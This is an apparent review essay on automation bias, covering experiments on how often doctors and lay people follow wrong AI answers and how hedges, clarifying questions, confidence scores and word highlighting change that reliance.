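To test whether doctors follow wrong advice more often because it comes from AI, researchers would need a control group that receives the same recommendations in the same words, but attributed to a colleague. If that group did equally badly, attributing the advice to AI would make no difference. A third group with no advice would show how many mistakes doctors make unaided. Warnings about AI make sense if doctors defer too much to machines in particular. If any plausible wrong advice misleads them, reducing the number of errors in the text would be more useful.

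Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used a control of this type in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish primary care doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a diagnostic signal. They labelled the signal as an AI prediction for some doctors and as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, for others. Its accuracy was the same under both labels. They were studying how doctors weigh AI against a familiar test, but another team could use the same design with planted errors.

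In a simulation from September 2026, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). An assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model followed each conversation. It showed the doctors possible diagnoses in a randomly selected set of consultations. In the rest, the doctors worked without its help while it ran out of sight, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

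When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who could not see it made the same mistake on their own in 38.8%. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The 55.8% figure alone would overstate the assistant's influence, because doctors make many of these errors without it. The overlap between the doctors' errors and the assistant's may be unusually large because the researchers chose difficult cases, in which misleading symptoms can lead both a doctor and a model to the same wrong diagnosis.

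On balance, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each consultation, and the list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. However, the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant look better than it would against normal practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

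*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) describes another trial by the team that ran the Pakistani trial. It tests whether confidence signals make doctors harder to mislead.

### Cognitive surrender

People followed wrong AI text much more often in research with puzzles. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

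The researchers put a ChatGPT window beside each problem. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification each time. Participants could question the chatbot, copy its answer or leave the window closed.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and solved 45.8% of the problems. Another 238 people had access to it. They solved 71.0% of the problems on which the chatbot was correct, 25 points more than the group without it. They solved 31.5% of the problems on which it was wrong, about 14 points less than that group (15 in the paper's abstract).

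In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, including a small online repeat of the first, the rate was 73.2%. This rate is lower largely because about half the people in the third experiment received money for right answers and feedback after each answer.

| Participants who opened the chat | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
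|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, in the laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

These percentages all exclude problems where a participant never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the problems where it was wrong.

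The 79.8% also includes many people who would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own. In every 100 cases where someone opened the chat and read a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, so at most 20 were right. If the people who opened the chat were as good at these problems as everyone else, about 46 would have been right without the chatbot. The wrong text thus reduced the number of right answers by about 26 in every 100, and most of the other people who followed it would probably have made a mistake without it. This estimate is rough, but it implies that participants would solve about 32% of all the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, close to the 31.5% that Shaw and Nave observed.

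The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. If the chatbot was wrong on half the problems, their accuracy was about 51%, only five or six points higher than for people working alone, so they were more overconfident. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every problem, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. In other experiments, people who saw AI answers said "I don't know" much less often.

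Money and feedback made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but did not eliminate the problem. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Immediate feedback would be hard to provide in medicine, where a doctor may learn weeks later, or never, that a diagnosis was wrong.

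People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but in the second experiment test scores made no reliable difference.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, while continuing to reason. Their measurements don't capture this distinction very well. They counted participants as surrendering whenever they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading whenever they rejected it and found the right one. Someone who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered.

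They also write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. In their experiment, a participant who copied the chatbot every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people scored working alone. Participants had no way of knowing that the chatbot was so unreliable, and anyone who had found ChatGPT dependable in daily life had a fair reason to believe it. These are reasons to follow the chatbot, but they don't justify the extra confidence.

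*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw advising people who want to protect their own skills to form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. Shaw also says the puzzles are a clean demonstration but don't show all the ways people use AI. A puzzle designed to trick people is a poor model of most diagnoses, and the participants had no professional knowledge they could use to check the chatbot's answer.

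### Doctors who answered before reading

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what people thought before they saw the AI text, which the Pakistani trial and the puzzle experiments did not do. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions. The doctors then read the answers of an AI system called CORA, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers.

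The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases and changed it in 17 (35%). The other six changes from right to wrong must have come when CORA was right. On Schemmer and colleagues' two scores, the doctors were about as good at resisting wrong advice as at accepting right advice, with a relative self-reliance of 0.65 and a relative AI reliance of 0.64.

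This 35% is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80% because it counts only people who started with the right answer. The comparable figure for the puzzles is about 56%, based on a rough estimate of 26 lost answers out of 46. Doctors answering questions in their own specialty still gave in less often, though this may be partly because they had committed to an answer first.

Since the errors were real, the counts also show roughly how often wrong text does harm overall. In 736 decisions, the doctors abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times (about 2%) and corrected a mistake 110 times (15%). The second figure probably overstates the AI's benefit, because every doctor had a second look at every question and some would have noticed their mistake without help. The balance would also be worse with a less accurate system or on harder questions.

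Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more. This result is more reassuring than the one from Pakistan, and the difference suggests that doctors' susceptibility depends on who they are and which cases they see.

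### Wrong labels without any prose

Doctors also follow wrong AI output that includes no argument. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI product suggested a category for each one on the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

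These losses are larger than those in the Pakistani trial, where the doctors had full written recommendations. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and the radiologists saw every suggestion whether they wanted it or not. Still, a large effect evidently does not require fluent prose. Many people worry that a chatbot's confident language makes automation bias worse. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A suitable test would give some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis in a well-written paragraph.

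In July 2026, Vinas, Blanco and Matute reported two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* on whether doctors learn that an AI is wrong when they see evidence of it. An AI system labelled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, when in fact all of them were equally sensitive. The doctors treated the patients one at a time and saw feedback that could have shown them the labels were false. The medicine had a medium effect on every patient in one experiment and no effect in the other.

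In both experiments, Vinas and colleagues found that the doctors generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the evidence against them. In the second experiment, the doctors also failed to realise that the medicine did not work. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was much easier to use because it showed whether each answer was right. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, who treated fictitious patients, had to infer the error from a series of outcomes, which is closer to how a doctor would discover a faulty system in practice.

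These were also labels rather than text, so the result may not apply to chatbots. A written explanation gives a doctor specific claims to compare with what happens to the patient, which might make the error easier to find. It might equally give the doctor a reason to dismiss outcomes that don't fit. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too, since doctors might have trusted false labels from a human specialist just as much.

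### Right answers that people fail to use

People can also reach the wrong answer after consulting a model that is able to solve the problem. In a randomised trial by researchers at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 people read short descriptions of common medical situations. Some consulted one of three widely available chatbots, and the rest used the sources they would normally use at home. Everyone then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where they should seek help.

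The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the same descriptions directly, but people using the models did so in under 35%. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, discusses the result in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Chatbot users were less likely to name the correct condition than people who used their normal sources, and no better at deciding where to seek help.

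The conversations suggest what went wrong. Chatbots often mentioned the relevant condition, but users did not always notice it or remember it at the end. In other cases, the user gave incomplete information or the chatbot misinterpreted a key detail.

Only part of the 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them comes from under-reliance, where a user overlooks the right condition in the chatbot's reply. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf asks a chatbot himself and doesn't think to mention his long flight. The chatbot may well suggest a muscle strain, and he may believe it. He has then followed wrong text, even though the model would have suggested a clot if he had mentioned the flight. The gap includes both kinds of error, and the totals don't show how much each contributes.

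The trial also shows why a model's score on written cases poorly predicts how much it will help the public. In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant facts, and selecting them is a large part of what a doctor does in a consultation. Developers have usually replaced the models by the time a trial like this is published, but the same researcher writes that studies of newer chatbots for patient triage suggest similar problems.

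Doctors are better at selecting the facts, but they don't always benefit from a capable model either. In an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources only. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself in an exploratory comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions, discusses this result alongside two later trials. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

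In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when the AI gives its opinion. The AI went first in one arrangement and second in another. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. This is relevant to Shaw's advice to answer first, because clinicians evidently benefited even when the AI's opinion came before their own. But again, the clinicians working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

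That last finding recurs across these trials, and it implies some under-reliance. A doctor who corrects some of the AI's mistakes and accepts everything else will always outperform it. If the two together do no better than the AI alone, the doctor must be overruling right answers about as often as she corrects wrong ones. Training doctors only to be more sceptical could make this worse, because they would reject more correct advice as well as catch more errors.

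### What doctors do with AI text in clinics

All of these experiments used invented patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two hospitals in western China with 111 specialists and 2,069 real patients or people accompanying them. Before the appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked for about three and a half minutes to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms. The chatbot then wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

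The researchers tested whether doctors copied the chatbot's conclusions by checking whether a classification program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a report from those of doctors who had not. The program did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The researchers also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

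This result is good evidence that the chatbot did not broadly change the doctors' notes, but weaker evidence about whether doctors followed wrong text. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases, and across the areas the researchers compared, the two openly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7%. In most of the remaining cases, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. If a doctor copies a diagnosis she would have reached anyway, her notes look the same as they would without the chatbot. A few copied errors among hundreds of ordinary notes would also be very hard for such a program to detect, and the researchers had no planted errors to look for.

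The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, which is too short to look anything up, but they were about to question the patient themselves, which is a reasonable way to check a preliminary diagnosis. Patients and other ordinary users usually have no such check, and the chatbot logs that Biswas and Lin studied can't show how often these users consult other sources.

The consultations that followed were also shorter, averaging 3.1 minutes compared with 4.4 minutes without a report. A doctor who no longer has to take a basic history can save that much time without any loss, but she also has less time to notice that the report is wrong.

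The specialists' opinions suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 doctors, 72 rated the chatbot useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. They probably would not have valued the suggestions this much if they had ignored them.

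## What hedging words do to reliance

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice came without any sign of doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people follow a wrong answer less often when it opens with a hedge. Later studies of hedging usually start from its results.

The 404 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One of the four groups had no AI. The other three saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search engine whose text came almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. The first of these three groups saw only answers without hedges. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as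 "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Measure | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
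| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who did not see the AI's answer reached the same answer 58.4% of the time. They were also the most accurate, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and nearly all of them searched the web.

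Kim and colleagues registered these comparisons before collecting data, so they could not choose the favourable ones afterwards. Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and confidence in the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" moved all three measures in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better, though Kim and colleagues lean towards that view. The only clear difference between the groups was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system.

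### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In an exploratory analysis, which deserves less weight, the researchers separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. People who saw plain answers gave the AI's wrong answer 67.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for people without AI. Within the two hedged groups, the researchers could also compare hedged answers with plain ones.

| Group | Followed wrong answers, plain | Followed wrong answers, hedged | Rejected right answers, plain | Rejected right answers, hedged |
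|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 56.4% | 48.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.2% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

Hedges on right answers caused some under-reliance. The effect was slight for first-person hedges, but for impersonal ones, a 12-point loss on right answers cancelled most of the 15-point gain on wrong ones. Even when a wrong answer was hedged, people followed it about half the time.

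In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on plain answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and more accurate on both than the group that never saw a hedge (63.9%). The occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the whole system rather than of the particular answer. That would be a sensible reaction to hedges that did not indicate which answers were wrong. Alternatively, this group may have happened to contain more careful people.

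Participants in the first-person group also reported doing their own web search more often after a hedge, for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering that particular question, which is a good reason to look it up. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, an interpretation that gives readers little reason to check the answer.

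Kim and colleagues warn against generalising too far from their results. Participants were answering set questions rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and the system was wrong half the time and hedged half the time, unlike most real systems.

### Why placement matters

Suppose a doctor reads 100 yes-or-no answers from a chatbot, of which 80 are right. She follows every unhedged answer and rejects half of the hedged ones without checking. When she rejects an answer, she chooses the opposite one, so she ends up wrong if the chatbot was right. The invented figures below compare two chatbots that each hedge 20 answers, in the same words.

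| Placement | Hedges on the 20 wrong answers | Hedges on the 80 right answers | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Well placed | 16 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 86 |
| Random | 4 | 16 | 18 | 8 | 74 |

The doctor makes six more correct decisions when hedges are well placed and six fewer when they are placed at random. The doctor responds to hedges the same way in both cases, so better training in how to respond would not eliminate the difference.

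A hedge is informative only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong, and even then hedging can make a doctor's decisions worse. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 40% of its wrong answers (8) and 20% of its right ones (16). A doctor who rejects half of the hedged answers without knowing which are wrong would reject four wrong answers and eight right ones. If she corrects the four but gets the eight wrong, she finishes with 76 right, compared with 80 if the chatbot had never hedged and she had accepted every answer. Hedging would help her only if most of the hedged answers were wrong.

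If she looked up half of the hedged answers in a reliable source instead of rejecting them, she would lose no right answers, and even random hedges would take her from 80 to 82. Checking probably explains why random hedges helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could search the web. Half of the hedged answers there were wrong, so rejecting them without checking would not have changed overall accuracy.

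Real models seem to place their hedges somewhat better than at random. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, and recorded unprompted hedges. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Using wording alone to tell right answers from wrong ones gave a discrimination score of 0.56, barely above chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, so a chatbot with other instructions might do better or worse.

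Whether hedges like these help depends on how often the model is wrong, and a more accurate model has to hedge more selectively for them to help. In that study the questions were hard, and 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, so doubting them would have helped. Out of 100 answers, a model that hedged at the same rates but was right 80% of the time would hedge about five wrong answers and nine right ones. The doctor who rejects half of the hedged answers would end up with about 78 right, slightly below the 80 she started with.

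Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one and placed it. Participants then said whether they would accept the placement, ask about it or change it. Most could not see the board. Those who read only the AI's original message accepted 79.0% of the right placements and 78.3% of the wrong ones, so the message didn't help them tell the two apart. Other groups saw the same message with a precise description of the chosen piece, with or without hedges.

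| What the AI's message added | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements and on no right ones | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Perfectly targeted hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements by about 21 points and of right ones by five, but targeting them required the answer key, which a working system would not have. In a more realistic version, the hedges were based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. That estimate did no better than chance on these placements, so the hedges were almost random. They reduced acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong ones by seven, and people distinguished right from wrong less well than they did with no hedges.

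The task was a puzzle with nothing at stake, and participants only said what they would do. Still, this study is the closest thing to a test of the worked example, and the result was the same. It also qualifies the proposal to match a model's phrases to its internal confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues tested, because matching can only work as well as that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

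### The same hedge in other settings

The effect of even a well-placed hedge varies. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 50 people each. Participants saw a question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", without the answer. They could rely on the AI or say they would look up the answer later. Relying on the AI won a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, though points did not affect their pay.

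In one experiment, each participant interacted with two AIs that used the same moderately confident phrases. One AI also used expressions of certainty, and the other also used expressions of doubt. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more when they came from the AI that also expressed doubt, and the difference reached 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's...". People evidently read "I'm pretty sure" as an admission of doubt when the AI also says "I'm certain", but as an endorsement when it also says "it could be". A doctor who switches between two chatbots could therefore respond differently to the same wording, even if both chatbots were equally accurate whenever they used it.

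People also relied on moderate phrases more often in mathematics questions (58.5%) than in law questions (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model does not work like a calculator.

The effect of human-like cues is easier to overstate. The paper reports a 30% difference in reliance linked to how competent people thought the AI was, but this compares people with different impressions of the same AI. Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. They made the AI seem much warmer and slightly more competent. They may therefore matter more over a long conversation than in a single reply, but the experiment did not test this.

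In the experiment with two AIs, people who saw only the phrase relied on expressions of certainty about 95% of the time and on expressions of doubt about 10% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people read a full answer with sources, a hedge reduced agreement by only 6 to 14 points. Fluent text after a hedge apparently removes much of its effect.

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate. Since the same level worked best in both cases, the benefit can't come from helping people tell good advice from bad. Perhaps moderate doubt keeps players thinking without making them dismiss the advice. However,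 results from a word game aren't enough to decide how a medical chatbot should express uncertainty.

At least one later attempt to reproduce the gain in accuracy failed. Participants faced a question with four options, and a hesitant AI answer steered them towards a wrong one. They were no more accurate than a control group and, if anything, slightly less so. One proposed explanation is that the hesitation seemed modest and made the AI more persuasive.

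A simpler reason may be that Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically had the right one. Diagnosis is much more like a question with four options, where rejecting one leaves three.

### Asking a question instead of hedging

Sometimes a model is uncertain because the user has left something out, and a clarifying question could help. Sadi and colleagues found that their five models sought clarification on only 33.7% of questions with a key detail missing. When the models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the full questions. Wrong answers contained hedges about as often in both cases, so the wording gave readers little warning that an answer was based on a guess about what they meant.

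Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, examined how it affects readers when an assistant does ask them questions before answering. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a requirement stated in the brief.

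In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. It followed that preference but recommended an option that would take two weeks. The participant could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
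|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges made people less likely to follow wrong answers. Clarifying questions, by contrast, made people 13 points more likely to accept flawed answers. They accepted sound answers more often by about the same margin, so they became more accepting in general but no worse at telling good answers from bad. They also felt less need to double-check, although their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

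Part of the increase is harmless. The questions made the answers fit people's preferences better, and requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11% of all answers. People named the mistake in 30% of flawed answers, down from 38%, but this drop could be chance.

The comparison within the group that answered questions is more worrying. When the mistake concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, people accepted the answer 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time. When it concerned another part, they accepted the answer 43% of the time and named the mistake 37% of the time. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. Zheng and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

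In a medical version, a chatbot might ask whether a patient prefers tablets or injections, then recommend tablets that are unsafe with the kidney disease he mentioned at the start. The experiments above did not test this, and a patient with his own health at stake might read more carefully than someone choosing a lock.

The experiment also fixed the number of flawed answers, so it measured how much clarifying questions reduced scrutiny but not how many errors they might prevent. If people accept 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them, the questions have to prevent a quarter of the flawed answers to keep the number accepted the same. For the patient with the swollen calf who doesn't think to mention his flight, a question about recent travel could easily be worth the reduced scrutiny.

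## Confidence scores, highlighting and warnings beside the text

Developers can also show a chatbot's uncertainty beside the text without changing its wording. The doctor with the swollen-calf patient might see a red background behind "muscle strain", "82% confident" under the reply, or a small notice that AI can make mistakes. The red background applies to two words, the percentage to the whole reply, and the notice to every reply the chatbot gives.

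Researchers tested such displays before chatbots became common. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) for the finding that numerical confidence improves trust calibration, meaning that people's trust more closely matches how likely the AI is to be right. Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions. If the display shows 55% and a doctor would be right 55% of the time by herself, the number doesn't help her choose between her answer and the AI's.

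Much of that earlier work used AI that produced a single label, such as "malignant", so one confidence score covered the whole output. A chatbot's answer contains many claims, and some may be much less reliable than others, so it seems natural to mark those.

### Marking words, arguments or the whole answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether marking smaller parts of an answer helps. Their participants were 192 adults in the United States. Nearly all had a degree, and none had a medical job. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each after reading an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. The set-up closely follows Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges.

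A quarter of the participants saw the answers with no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The model itself wrote the percentages shown to both of these groups. The fourth group saw the words on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

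| | No display | Whole answer | Arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Said they relied on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

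An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display. None of the displays made people more accurate.

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the researchers' statistical model, highlighting multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.62. With highlights, people followed right answers 88.6% of the time, up from 82.7% without them, and wrong answers 57.3% of the time, up from 51.7%. The paper also gives a second set of percentages, in which agreement with wrong answers rose more, from 47.2% to 58.3%.

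The gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones roughly cancelled because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the highlights would raise their accuracy from about 76% to 79%. But that gain would come only from deferring more to a fairly good AI, and copying its answer every time would get them to 80%.

The argument diagram reduced checking. People opened a link on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI any more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information. The same model wrote the answer and the objections to it, so the objections could easily leave a factual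 error uncorrected, even though a list of arguments against a claim looks like the result of a check.

Less checking did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, perhaps because the answers were hard to check. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right. Skipping a check does more harm when the answer is easy to verify, as when a doctor can look up a dose in a reliable formulary.

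The diagram and the single percentage also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.40 and 0.23 standard deviations. That may be an improvement, since people rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but were right only about two-thirds of the time. However, their confidence did not fall noticeably more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so people became less sure in general without learning which of the AI's answers to doubt.

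### Why finer marking did not reveal the errors

Part of the problem with highlighting low-probability words in red is that probability measures how predictable a word was, which may have nothing to do with whether it is true. If a model splits the probability between "often" and "commonly", both words get a low probability even though either would be fine. A false statement in familiar medical phrasing may get almost no red.

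Averaging over the pieces of a word can also hide doubt, as it did for "anticholinergic toxicity". If a drug name has three pieces, and the model gives the first a probability of 40% and the others 99%, the displayed uncertainty for the whole word is only

1 − (0.40 × 0.99 × 0.99)^(1/3) = 0.27

so the reader sees a fairly pale red.

Marking one word also makes the unmarked words look safe. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people locally, which would explain why agreement rose. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what to check, while others found them distracting and called them "visual noise". Nobody told participants how to combine dozens of shades into a single yes-or-no decision.

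The researchers wanted to show what current systems produce, so they did not select answers for which the model's uncertainty was informative. A wrong answer could therefore appear with little sign of uncertainty. Better estimates might have changed the results, so this experiment can't show that accurate marks on individual claims would fail.

The study also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays looked different and the researchers obtained the uncertainty differently for each. A bar, a diagram and coloured text might affect people differently even if they contained the same information. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and design, which is reasonable for testing realistic displays. With three displays and about a dozen measures, one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

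Highlighting can also reduce agreement. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's text reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues found the opposite effect on agreement, but in both cases people did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Highlighting seems more promising when it marks what a reader will need to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that programmers finished their tasks faster when a tool highlighted the code they were likely to edit. Programmers can often test a highlighted line by running the code, but a patient reading about a drug usually has no similar way to check what it says.

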